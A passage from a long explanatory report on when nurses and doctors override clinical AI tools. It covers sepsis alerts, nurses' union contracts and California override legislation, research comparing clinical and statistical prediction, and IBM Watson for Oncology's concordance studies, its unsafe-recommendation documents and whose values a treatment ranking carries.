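It is also unclear whether Hart was right about the fluids, because neither account reveals whether the woman had sepsis or how she fared. She may well have had it, since dialysis catheters are a common route for infection. The usual starting dose for a septic patient with very low blood pressure is 30 millilitres per kilogram, or 1.8 litres for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. Doctors disagree about how far to cut that for patients with kidney failure. Khan and colleagues (2020) found in a retrospective study that septic patients with kidney failure, heart failure or cirrhosis who got the full dose were no more likely to need a breathing tube than those who got less. But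 the study was small and observational, and doctors may have given less fluid to the patients they were most worried about. Still, Hart clearly noticed something that a doctor needed to know before anyone started the drip.

Hart objected that the fluids might be unsafe, a concern that applied whether or not the woman had sepsis. If she did, a perfect sepsis model would also have flagged her and set off the same protocol and the same argument. In that case, improving the model's accuracy, the subject of most research on the Epic alert, would not have helped.

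### How an alert becomes an order

Protocols usually leave out the probability that comes with a prediction. In the 2021 Michigan study, about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. A hospital that attaches a fluid order to such an alert turns a modest suspicion into an instruction, and the nurse who receives it cannot tell whether the score only just crossed the threshold. In Hart's account, the charge nurse told him to follow the protocol and did not argue that the woman probably had sepsis.

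Hospitals have good reasons for working this way. Sepsis treatment works better when it starts early, and a protocol spares staff an argument over every patient. If any nurse could drop it on a hunch, it would lose much of its value. But the nurse at the bedside, who has the latest information about the patient, has the least authority of anyone involved. A nurse who follows the protocol doesn't have to explain why, while one who refuses has to argue with a supervisor as a sick patient waits, and risks discipline afterwards. Scientific American observes that Hart's clinical objection came across, at least at first, as defiance.

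Much depends on when the hospital involves a doctor. At St. Rose, Hart was supposed to start fluids immediately, and a physician got involved only after overhearing him. At Duke, a nurse reviewed the alert and then phoned a doctor. cur.at's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* quotes a Duke nurse who says the nurses would gather more information "to arm ourselves for that phone call." Having to make that call is also awkward for a nurse, but it gives her a reason to look for facts that the alert left out.

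A nurse can look for facts the software lacks only if she knows what it already uses. Madeleine Clare Elish, an ethnographer who studied the Duke system, found that staff had made up their own explanations for its flags. One nurse thought it searched the record for keywords, which it did not. Someone who believes the software has read every note will assume it knows about the patient's dialysis. A doctor advised colleagues to trust the system because it was probably smarter than clinicians. The team changed its training and documentation after feedback from nurses.

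Other protocols take up nurses' time rather than requiring them to give a treatment. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, and that bedside staff must evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be in danger. That figure is his own estimate, and a false-alert rate of half would be very low for sepsis alerts. Kaiser replied that it tests its tools rigorously and that care teams still make the decisions. Both accounts may be right, because a nurse can be free to decide about each patient and still have no say over which patient she sees next.

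### What nurses have asked for and won

National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, published a survey of 2,300 members in 2024. According to Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*, 29% of respondents said they could not override the AI with their own clinical judgement, and 48% said that automated reports often failed to match their assessments. Union members who answer a survey about AI are not a random sample of nurses, and a mismatch doesn't show whether the nurse or the report was wrong. But the 29% figure concerns workplace rules, which nurses are well placed to describe. According to MeriTalk, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts says nurses have told him they need permission to depart from a recommendation.

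The union wants a say in which tools a hospital adopts and protection from discipline for nurses who disregard them. It has made more progress on the first.

The union at Mission Hospital in North Carolina says its 2024 contract stops the hospital from using AI without the union's approval. The hospital did not comment. Almost 15,000 New York nurses went on strike in January 2026, and the deals for about 10,500 of them, at Montefiore and Mount Sinai, included AI protections as well as terms on pay and staffing, according to Fortune (2026). Nurses disagreed over whether the contracts went far enough in several areas, according to HealthLeaders' *NYC nurses strike sees wins, but some nurses say contracts fall short* (2026). In September, Kaiser nurses in California picketed over AI and short staffing (Vinasco, 2026, *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns*).

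A say over purchases does little to help a nurse while she is caring for a patient, so the California Nurses Association sponsored two bills in the state legislature.

One of them, AB 2575, would have barred employers from retaliating against a health worker for overriding a tool or relying on it. An early version protected any override the worker judged appropriate for the patient. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) narrowed this to retaliation "based solely on" the override, and added that workers must still meet the normal standard of care. That is a large concession, because an employer can nearly always find a second reason to punish the worker, such as a delay in treatment or a rude exchange with a supervisor.

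Hospitals and the state's main doctors' association opposed the bill anyway. California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) claims that the bill would let workers override a tool without review or supervision, and would expose a hospital to liability if it dealt with a clinician's mistake through peer review or discipline. The letter exaggerates if the final bill kept the sentence about the standard of care, because overriding a tool would not then have excused a bad decision. But the letter is right that discipline would be difficult. If a hospital disciplines a nurse for withholding fluids from a septic patient, the hospital will say it is correcting an error, the nurse will say she is being punished for an override, and somebody will have to decide who is right.

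Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026, largely over this problem. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and objected that the labor commissioner, who would have heard the complaints, lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and asked the legislature to try again.

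He signed the other bill, AB 1979, on the same day. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that, from January 2027, hospitals and clinics in California must take reasonable steps to preserve licensed staff's ability to exercise independent judgement when a tool informs care. The hospital and medical associations had become neutral on this bill once its sponsor narrowed it, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*. Neither the sponsor's office nor the nurses' union could give an example of an existing use of AI that the bill would ban. A California nurse in Hart's position will have a law that supports her judgement in principle, but not the specific protection from punishment that her union wanted.

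A federal bill would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), which Markey introduced with Richard Blumenthal, would require hospitals to permit timely overrides. According to PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview*, hospitals would also need a committee that includes non-managers and labour representatives, and the bill would restrict the sharing of override data that identifies individual clinicians. The bill went to a Senate committee in October 2025, and the overview still listed it there.

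### The argument from missing information

Hart's case illustrates a better argument for overrides than the ones nurses' unions often make, which appeal to a nurse's licence or to the human touch. This argument doesn't depend on nurses being special.

1. A tool's output depends only on the inputs it receives.
2. Facts that ought to change the decision are sometimes missing from those inputs.
3. Clinicians notice such facts and weigh them well enough that their overrides do more good than harm.

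If all of this is true, a hospital that lets clinicians override its tools will treat patients better than one that doesn't, even if the tools are more accurate than the clinicians on average.

Developers can include signs of a nurse's unease in the data a prediction tool uses. The CONCERN warning system does this by using changes in nurses' behaviour that can signal worry. According to CU Anschutz, it tracks more frequent assessments and measurements at unusual hours, which appear in the record even when the nurse writes nothing about being worried. Rossetti and colleagues (2025) tested the system in a randomised trial across 74 hospital units and found that patients' risk of death was about 36% lower on the units that used it.

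Like the first Epic model, CONCERN depends on what clinicians have already noticed, so it would have less to detect if nurses waited for the score instead of making extra checks. But it can also alert doctors to a nurse's worry that they don't yet share.

Models also sometimes lack decisive facts. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley researcher who builds and audits medical algorithms, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data that the clinician has, such as how patients answer questions and how they walk. A similar gap appeared when UC Davis Health piloted the BioButton, a chest sensor that continuously tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, on a bone marrow transplant unit. Nurses there were told that it could help catch bleeding strokes early. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative on the unit, objected that those vital signs change late in a stroke, and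 that the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking the patient, none of which the sensor measured.

UC Davis dropped the BioButton after about a year. Beebe says nurses were catching the sickest patients much faster than the device was. The hospital says, more mildly, that the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. It declined to adopt the tool after comparing it with what its staff could already do. Few of the hospitals that bought sepsis alerts seem to have made that comparison first.

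Sometimes the missing fact concerns the treatment that past patients received. In an experiment described in the California committee's analysis, researchers trained models on 15,000 pneumonia patients to find those at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended sending people with asthma home. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals had given these patients extra care, and fewer of them died as a result. The model correctly learned that asthmatic patients tended to survive, but it could not learn that more of them would die without that care if the hospital followed its recommendation. A doctor would see the problem immediately, and somebody noticed it before the model reached patients.

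### Whether clinicians weigh the missing facts well

Noticing a fact is a different skill from weighing it correctly, and psychologists have studied the second skill for seventy years. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who also treated patients, reviewed the early studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The studies compared professionals' forecasts with those of simple formulas, on questions such as whether a student would do well or a parolee would reoffend. Meehl counted between 16 and 20 usable studies, depending on how strict he was, and in all but one the formula did at least as well as the professional.

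*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared clinicians' predictions with those of mechanical methods, meaning any fixed procedure that always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Across 136 studies from medicine and psychology, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, compared with 6% to 16% for clinicians. Clinicians' experience did not narrow the gap.

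Many of these studies gave the clinician and the formula the same file, so they may not test the argument from missing information, which is about facts that only the clinician has. Grove and Meehl suggested in 1996 that extra information, along with chance, probably explained the few studies in which clinicians did better. But Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did relatively worse when they had data from an interview with the patient, the sort of source that is supposed to give people their advantage. An interview gives clinicians more facts, but also more chances to be swayed by something irrelevant.

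Meehl thought people should sometimes overrule the formula. He imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would set the equation aside, because the injury is certain, almost settles the question, and is too rare for the equation to have included.

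The dialysis catheter is a good example of a broken-leg exception, except that it isn't rare, since plenty of emergency patients are on dialysis. Hart could see it without any special intuition, and he knew from his training why it mattered. Because such patients are common, the case reveals a fault in the protocol as much as it supports overrides. A hospital can require a doctor to review the fluid order for any patient with kidney failure, so that the next patient's safety doesn't depend on having a nurse as stubborn as Hart. Overrides are most needed for exceptions that nobody has thought of yet and that therefore have no rule to cover them.

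Beebe describes a different kind of judgement when she says she sometimes doesn't feel right about a patient because of how their skin looks or feels. This impression could be valuable, but it is weaker evidence than a broken leg, and people tend to treat weak impressions as decisive. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

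Even a good nurse can be wrong in most of her objections. Suppose a protocol generates 1,000 orders, of which 50 are wrong for a reason that only someone at the bedside could see. The nurse spots 40 of the 50, but she also objects mistakenly to 6% of the 950 sound orders, which is 57. Only 41% of her 97 objections are right. Her overrides have a low positive predictive value for the same reason that alerts do, which is that the problem they are meant to catch is rare.

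Whether her objections are worth having depends on what an objection does. If it cancels the treatment, they are worthwhile only if a bad order does, on average, at least 1.4 times as much harm as losing a good one (57 divided by 40). If it brings a doctor to the bedside for five minutes, the 57 mistakes take up a few hours of doctors' time and cause some short delays, which is a small burden for 40 correct objections. Hart's refusal worked in the second way, and he didn't decide the treatment himself. Giving nurses the right to stop and get a doctor requires much less confidence in their accuracy than giving them the final decision, so hospitals unwilling to do the second could still do the first.

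### Doctors and heart attacks

The most serious evidence against trusting clinicians with the missing facts comes partly from Obermeyer himself. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained a model to predict, from information available during the visit, which patients' tests would find a blockage that needed treatment, then compared its predictions with what doctors had done.

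Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as very low risk, and those tests rarely found anything. They also left many high-risk patients untested. In their defence, the doctors may have had information that the model lacked. If a patient who looked risky on paper was plainly fine in person, the doctor was right to skip the test.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked this in two ways. They followed the untested high-risk patients and found that many later died or had heart attacks or other serious events, which should not have happened if doctors had been picking out the healthy ones. They also compared emergency shifts when staff tested more patients with shifts when they tested fewer. Patients don't choose their shift, so this works a little like a randomised experiment. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing were less likely to die, while extra testing did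 little for low-risk patients.

The doctors seem to have used too simple a picture of risk. They gave too much weight to striking symptoms that fit the stereotype of a heart attack, especially chest pain, and too little to less striking facts in the record. So Obermeyer can consistently hold that models lack important information and that doctors misuse the information they have, because the gaps in the models' information don't make up for the doctors' mistakes.

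The study is limited as evidence about overrides because the doctors never saw the model's predictions. A doctor who sees a high score and then looks for a reason to dismiss it might do better or worse than one who never considered the risk. Trials of doctors working with AI, covered in a later section, address this more directly. But the study does show that an experienced doctor who disagrees with a model doesn't necessarily know something the prediction leaves out.

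### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions fast, tried to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains regular cues to what will happen next and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, while long-range political forecasting meets neither. They also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to whether someone is right, since people with bad feedback can be as sure of themselves as people with good feedback.

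In one of their examples, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before the blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how. Interviewers drew out the cues the nurses were using. Some were not in the medical literature at the time, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Nurses on such units are well placed to learn because they watch the same few patients for a whole shift, and a baby who is getting worse usually shows it within hours. Mitchell, an intensive care nurse, works under similar conditions and says he can sometimes see trouble before it appears on the monitor or in the lab results. His claim is worth taking seriously, though he will better remember the patients who collapsed than those who looked bad and recovered.

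Feedback in emergency care is more mixed. A nurse learns within minutes whether a drug has raised a patient's blood pressure, but she may never learn whether a patient had sepsis, because the patient has moved to a ward by the time anyone knows. A doctor who sends someone home without a heart test gets feedback only if the patient comes back to the same hospital, and so gets none if the patient dies at home. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found mistakes in these testing decisions, where doctors lack the feedback they need to learn.

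So nurses' intuition is probably more reliable about whether a patient is getting worse than about the cause, and more reliable on a ward than in the emergency department. Hart worked in an emergency department, but he based his objection on the patient's catheter rather than on intuition. When a nurse objects, a supervisor would do better to ask what the nurse saw than how sure the nurse is.

Protocols can also interfere with learning. If every flagged patient gets fluids within minutes, no nurse finds out which of them would have been fine without them. Someone who trained on such a ward might have ten years of experience but very little feedback about sepsis. But Kahneman and Klein note that people also do worse than algorithms in highly predictable settings, because their attention lapses. A nurse probably can't monitor eight patients' breathing all night as steadily as a sensor can.

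### Whether overrides turn out right

We can learn most directly whether overrides do more good than harm by following them up. Little published evidence of this kind exists for predictive alerts, and that was still true in 2025 and 2026. Hospitals often count how many alerts staff dismiss. For instance, clinicians at the hospitals that used the Johns Hopkins system confirmed 38% of the sepsis alerts they evaluated. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the rest were correct dismissals or missed cases.

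Overrides are hard to judge partly because they change what happens next. If Hart's patient had received the fluids and done well, Hart's refusal would have looked wrong, but nobody can observe how the same patient does both with and without the fluids. Sepsis alerts are easier to study than most recommendations, including treatment orders, because researchers can check how many patients developed sepsis after a clinician dismissed the alert.

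The closest medical evidence comes from drug-safety alerts, which follow fixed rules to warn prescribers of allergies, interactions and excessive doses. Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) had reviewers assess overridden drug alerts in intensive care, and the reviewers judged about 82% of the overrides appropriate. That is a good record for the clinicians, but it partly reflects how many pointless alerts the software produced. A clinician who ignored every alert would also be right most of the time. A low overall error rate can also hide the danger of the 18% of overrides that were mistakes. Harmful or potentially harmful events were about six times as common after those as after the appropriate ones.

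In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied overrides outside medicine, by judges who received an algorithm's advice on which defendants to release before trial. When they overrode the advice, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic facts.

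Judges aren't nurses, and they get worse feedback than intensive care nurses do, but the result fits the argument that some people use information the model lacks to improve on its predictions, and that averaging over everyone hides this. A hospital could find out which objections its staff get right by recording what the nurse saw, what the doctor then did and what happened to the patient. Nurses will only give honest reasons if the record can't be used to punish them, which is a practical reason for the protection the unions asked for. It also supports the hospitals' demand for review, if the purpose of the review is to correct the protocol.

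## Watson for Oncology and the choice of cancer treatment

The argument from missing information is strongest when one more fact would show which decision is right. But in cancer care, two patients with the same tumour and test results can reasonably choose different treatments, because one wants to live as long as possible and the other can't face months of nausea. IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked treatments from a patient's medical details, so it would have given both the same list. Hospitals on five continents signed up for it before it fell out of favour.

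### How Watson ranked treatments

Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the news site STAT, describes how Jupiter Medical Center in Florida used the tool. A nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details, then clicked "Ask Watson". The doctors received a list of treatments coloured green for recommended, orange for worth considering and red for not recommended. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

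Watson was already famous for winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Its treatment rankings came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK) in New York, although an IBM sales representative claimed that it could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. At one training session, three MSK oncologists met with five IBM engineers and decided what Watson should recommend when bladder cancer persists after six rounds of chemotherapy. The options were removing the bladder, which the surgeon said seldom cures such patients, and more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The radiation oncologist pointed out that no trial had shown whether either option deserved green, the colour for recommended treatments, but they had to choose colours anyway.

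Watson's training did not take into account how long patients lived after each treatment, so Watson was in effect predicting what MSK's doctors would choose. Andrew Seidman, one of its lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that vast experience is the next best thing to a randomised trial. His defence is fair, because a doctor who sees a rare cancer once a year would be glad to phone a specialist at MSK, and Watson offered something similar. But she needs to know that the advice reflects the opinion of MSK's doctors, and some customers didn't know this. A senior doctor at Jupiter, for example, told patients that Watson was "a worldwide consultation".

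Watson also searched the medical literature, but only for articles to accompany a recommendation that MSK's training had already determined. The articles did not always match the recommendation. Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in South Korea, sometimes asked Watson about a patient whose cancer had not spread to her lymph nodes. Watson would recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy he normally used only after such spread, but could not explain why. The study it cited in support was of patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes.

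### The separate project at MD Anderson

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston never used Watson for Oncology, although people often cite the hospital as the tool's biggest failure. It was building its own system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, with IBM's technology to give community oncologists the kind of advice its own specialists would give. At the launch in 2013, an MD Anderson doctor promised that "the ultimate decision rests in the hands of the clinicians", according to The Texas Tribune (2013).

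The hospital spent $62.1 million on the project, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). The trade magazine CIO reports that almost $40 million went to IBM and more than $21 million to the consultancy PwC. The first contract dates from June 2012, and the hospital extended it 12 times as the project grew. The system was supposed to advise on one blood cancer, then on five more, then on lung cancer. In 2016 the hospital moved its patient records to Epic, and nobody adapted the system to read them. IBM and the university agreed that it was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use".

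University of Texas auditors examined MD Anderson's purchasing for the project and found that the hospital had bypassed procurement rules. They said their report was not an opinion on the system's science or capabilities, which an outside consultant was reviewing separately. IBM made the same point to Engadget (2017) and called the pilot a success. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, staff told the auditors that the system's lung cancer recommendations agreed with experts 90% of the time. OncologyLive's *IBM Seeks Niche for Watson for Oncology* reports that the hospital halted the pilot because of the audit, but IBM had already ended its support on September 1, 2016, and the auditors' report is dated that November.

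Lynda Chin, who led the project, gave STAT reasons that had more to do with the technology. Her team spent many hours teaching the software to read medical records, which contained abbreviations and mistakes. She also thought that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which kinds of patient respond to which drug. Having too few patients would have limited any system that tried to learn from outcomes, but Watson for Oncology avoided this problem by learning from doctors' preferences.

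### What agreement with doctors measures

Researchers mostly judged Watson for Oncology by concordance, the share of patients for whom its advice matched what local doctors chose. They usually compared its advice with that of a tumour board, a meeting where surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on a patient's treatment. IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* reports 96% agreement for lung cancer at Manipal Hospitals in India, and 73% for high-risk colon cancer at Gil Medical Center in South Korea. For certain gastric cancers at Gil, agreement was 49%, which IBM attributed to differences in guidelines and drug availability. A hospital in Copenhagen found agreement of about 33% and decided not to buy the system.

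Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 studies of Watson and reported a range of 23.2% to 95.8%. The top figure comes from just 24 Chinese patients with ovarian cancer. The review's data include a figure below that range, 11.9% for 42 Chinese patients with gastric cancer.

Some of this variation depends on what counts as a match. Most researchers counted the doctors' choice as a match if Watson had marked it green or orange, and the proportions differ a great deal in the studies that Wu and colleagues collected:

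| Patients | Matched green | Matched orange | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 638 with breast cancer, India | 62% | 31% | 93% |
| 1,301 with breast cancer, China | 25.1% | 44.3% | 69.4% |
| 656 with colorectal cancer, South Korea | 48.9% | 16.9% | 65.8% |
| 102 with metastatic breast cancer, China | 17.7% | 9.8% | 27.5% |

In the larger Chinese study, Watson's top option matched the doctors' choice for only a quarter of patients. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) covered 65 patients with advanced gastric cancer at Gil. Agreement was 41.5% counting only green options and 87.7% counting orange options as well. When orange options count, marking more of them raises the agreement rate but gives doctors less help in choosing.

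Even a strict measure of agreement would not show whether Watson was right. Suppose a tumour board picks the best treatment for 80 patients out of 100. A perfect tool would agree with the board on those 80 and score 80%, while a tool that copied the board, mistakes included, would score 100% without changing any patient's treatment. A hospital can only gain from a tool's advice when the tool disagrees with its doctors and is right, and each such case lowers the tool's concordance score.

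A change in South Korean insurance shows that the agreement rate may be a poor measure of quality. Among patients with metastatic colorectal cancer, agreement with Watson was 64.2% before the national insurer began paying for biologic drugs, a newer type of treatment. Doctors then started prescribing these drugs while Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy, and agreement fell to 20.3%. If the new drugs were an improvement, agreement was higher when patients were getting the worse treatment.

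Three of the studies in the review also examined whether agreement with Watson was related to survival. One of them, *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020), found that patients with gastric cancer lived an average of 30.0 months when their treatment matched Watson's advice and 16.4 months when it didn't. Watson's advice may not explain this difference, because doctors often depart from standard treatment when a patient is too old or frail for it, and such patients tend to die sooner anyway. The researchers adjusted for other recorded differences between the patients, but medical records capture frailty poorly. Wu and colleagues raise a similar concern about one of the colorectal cancer studies, where advanced disease was associated with both lower agreement and shorter survival.

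OncologyLive describes a study of 1,000 patients at Manipal in which the tumour board changed its decision in 13.6% of cases after seeing Watson's information. More than half of the changes followed newer evidence Watson supplied. Shridar Ganesan, an oncologist at Rutgers, objected that nobody had shown the changes were for the better.

*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) compared how often different kinds of US oncologist agreed with Watson on breast cancer cases. Breast specialists agreed 80.8% of the time, whether or not they saw its advice. Blood cancer specialists agreed 60.7% of the time without the advice and 88.5% with it. The study judged answers by whether they matched Watson's, so the increase could be automation bias. But the breast specialists had often reached the same answers as Watson independently,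 which makes it more likely that Watson was moving the other doctors towards good treatment. This is probably the best evidence in Watson's favour, and it suggests that the tool was most useful to doctors working outside their own field.

A low rate of agreement can still help a hospital decide whether to buy a tool. The Danish hospital learned that its oncologists would override Watson about two times in three, because they thought it relied too heavily on American studies. They may have been wrong about some of those patients, but a tool that doctors reject that often would have been a poor buy.

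### The internal documents

In July 2018 STAT reported on slides that Andrew Norden, then IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had presented in June and July 2017. The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* describes one example, in which Watson recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. The drug's label carries the strongest type of US warning against use in patients with severe bleeding.

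According to the documents, the problems arose because one or two doctors had trained the system on a small number of cases that engineers had made up. MSK replied that it had originally used real patients' cases, and that IBM later switched to synthetic ones because standards of care change too fast for old records to be a good guide. This is a sensible reason to avoid old cases, but it doesn't explain why so few doctors wrote the answers, or why IBM kept telling customers that the advice came from real patients' data.

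The Daily Beast reported that a doctor at Jupiter had called the product "a piece of shit" in comments to IBM. "We bought it for marketing and with hopes that you would achieve the vision," the doctor said, adding that the hospital couldn't use it for most cases. STAT had reported a milder reaction from Jupiter's doctors in 2017. At a meeting about a 73-year-old with lung cancer, one doctor said "It's fine" after Watson suggested a chemotherapy that the doctors had already identified.

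IBM told STAT that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation" (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). The company said it had released 11 updates in a year and that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products. The number of hospitals doesn't measure quality, but the updates might have fixed some of the faults, since the slides were a year old. Nobody reported harm to a patient, and MSK said it believed that the unsafe recommendations came from system testing and that no real patient had received them.

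An oncologist would almost certainly have caught the mistake about the bleeding man. But Watson's strongest selling point was its value to hospitals without oncologists. At UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had none, doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to a manager whose company was the hospital's majority owner. Those patients may well have received better care than a generalist could have offered alone, but they had no oncologist to notice when the advice was dangerous.

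### How hospitals gave it up

Korean hospitals were among Watson's most enthusiastic customers, partly for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Pusan National University Hospital wanted to stop local cancer patients from taking the train to Seoul for treatment, according to Korea Biomedical Review's *Hospital introduces oncology, genomics for 1st time in Korea*. It and five other hospitals outside the capital formed a consortium of Watson users to compete with the large Seoul hospitals. Like Jupiter, these hospitals bought Watson partly to attract patients, and a hospital that buys a tool for that purpose benefits as soon as it announces the purchase.

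Problems appeared once doctors used Watson for Oncology. Konyang University Hospital in Daejeon reported overall agreement with Watson's recommendations above 90%, but only 50% for gastric cancer, which is much more common in Korea than in the West. Korean researchers found that national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. In June 2019, Song wrote in *Konyang University Hospital adds Watson for genomic data analysis* that Watson for Oncology was "quickly losing popularity" in Korean hospitals, although Konyang was adding a second IBM product.

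Hospitals could adapt Watson to local practice, but doing so removed much of the reason to have it. Doctors at Bumrungrad, a hospital in Bangkok, followed Japanese guidelines for gastric cancer, and Watson's advice didn't fit their patients unless it was adapted. The manager of the hospital's Watson programme said the doctors saw no point in teaching Watson guidelines that it would then repeat back to them.

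Simpler software did better than Watson at reproducing a tumour board's decisions. Wu and colleagues report that EasyOncology, a German system that follows treatment guidelines like a flowchart, matched the board for 99% of 1,873 patients with prostate cancer. A hospital that mainly wanted to check its decisions against guidelines could have used simpler software instead of Watson.

Dark Daily relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Watson was losing partners and clients. In 2022 IBM decided to sell its health division, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Fired Artificial Intelligence*. The sale shows that the business disappointed IBM, but not whether patients treated with Watson's help did better or worse than they would have without it.

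### Whose values a ranking carries

In *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), Rosalind McDougall, an ethicist at the University of Melbourne, used Watson to make a different criticism, which would apply even if all of Watson's medical facts were correct. To rank treatments, someone has to decide how much weight to give survival, side effects, cost and whatever else the patient cares about. If the software's makers decide this in advance without telling anyone, she argues, medicine moves back towards the days when doctors told patients what was good for them.

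Take an invented choice between a harsh chemotherapy, after which patients live 14 months on average, and a mild one, after which they live 11. Let *w* be how much a patient values a month on the harsh treatment, compared with a month on the mild one. The harsh treatment is better for her if

14 × *w* > 11,

which is true when *w* is above about 0.79. Someone who would barely notice the side effects, with a *w* of 0.95, should choose the harsh treatment. Someone who would spend the time too sick to see her grandchildren might put *w* at 0.5, and should choose the mild one. A tool that ranks treatments by survival alone has set *w* to 1 for everybody. More data on survival would make the 14 and the 11 more accurate, but it can't tell anyone what *w* is for a particular patient.

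Patients' wishes and means accounted for some of Watson's disagreements with doctors. In one Chinese study in Wu and colleagues' review, 200 women were to have drug treatment alongside surgery for breast cancer, and Watson's advice differed from the treatment chosen for about 46 of them. Roughly nine of the 46 refused the recommended treatment because their insurance wouldn't pay for it, and four more refused for other reasons. In another 32 cases, the chemotherapy chosen was different. Some of those choices may also have reflected values, such as caution about side effects. Doctors in Taiwan, for instance, often gave lower doses than Watson's American trainers did for this reason.

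Ezio Di Nucci, a philosopher in Copenhagen, replied in *Should We Be Afraid of Medical AI?* (2019) that McDougall had failed to distinguish advice from decisions. Watson recommended treatments, but doctors and patients remained free to choose others. It also gave them some of the information they needed to do so. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* notes that doctors could see survival rates and the frequency of side effects for a treatment they selected. At Gil, patients received a printed packet of treatment options and articles, which they could use to argue with their doctors.

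This is a good reply, but advice can make a treatment harder to choose without ruling it out. Patients at Gil sat in a room with five doctors and a large screen showing Watson's recommendations and the survival rates for those treatments. Uhn Lee, who ran the programme, praised it for helping junior doctors stand up to senior ones, because a senior doctor would be humiliated if he kept pushing for another treatment despite the figures on the screen. That was an improvement when he was defending a habit that the evidence contradicted, but it also made it harder for him to say that he thought the patient would prefer a gentler treatment.

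Another reply is that software can collect patients' preferences and use them as an input, which McDougall herself proposed under the name "value-flexible" AI. In the invented example, the program would collect the patient's views on side effects before ranking the options. But many patients don't arrive with settled preferences. They work out how much they mind a side effect by hearing what it is like and talking it over, often with family. A questionnaire completed before that conversation might record a guess, which the program would then use as a precise number.

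Doctors also impose values, sometimes without noticing. Agreement with Watson fell sharply for older patients in several studies, probably in part because local doctors chose gentler treatment for them. Some of those patients must have been too frail for anything else. But an oncologist who gives a healthy 76-year-old gentler treatment without asking what she wants has also chosen a *w* on her behalf. McDougall's argument supports the patient's judgement more directly than the clinician's. It favours the clinician over Watson only if the clinician finds out what the patient wants.

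A patient can ask a biased doctor why he recommends surgery, and can see another doctor if she dislikes the answer. If hospitals everywhere consult the same biased software, the second doctor may give her the same ranking of treatments for the same unstated reasons. But a bias in one program is easier to find and correct than the different biases of thousands of doctors. Finding and correcting it would require the maker to publish how it weighed survival against everything else. IBM instead marketed MSK's preferences as the product of enormous amounts of data.

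### A Dutch attempt to include preferences

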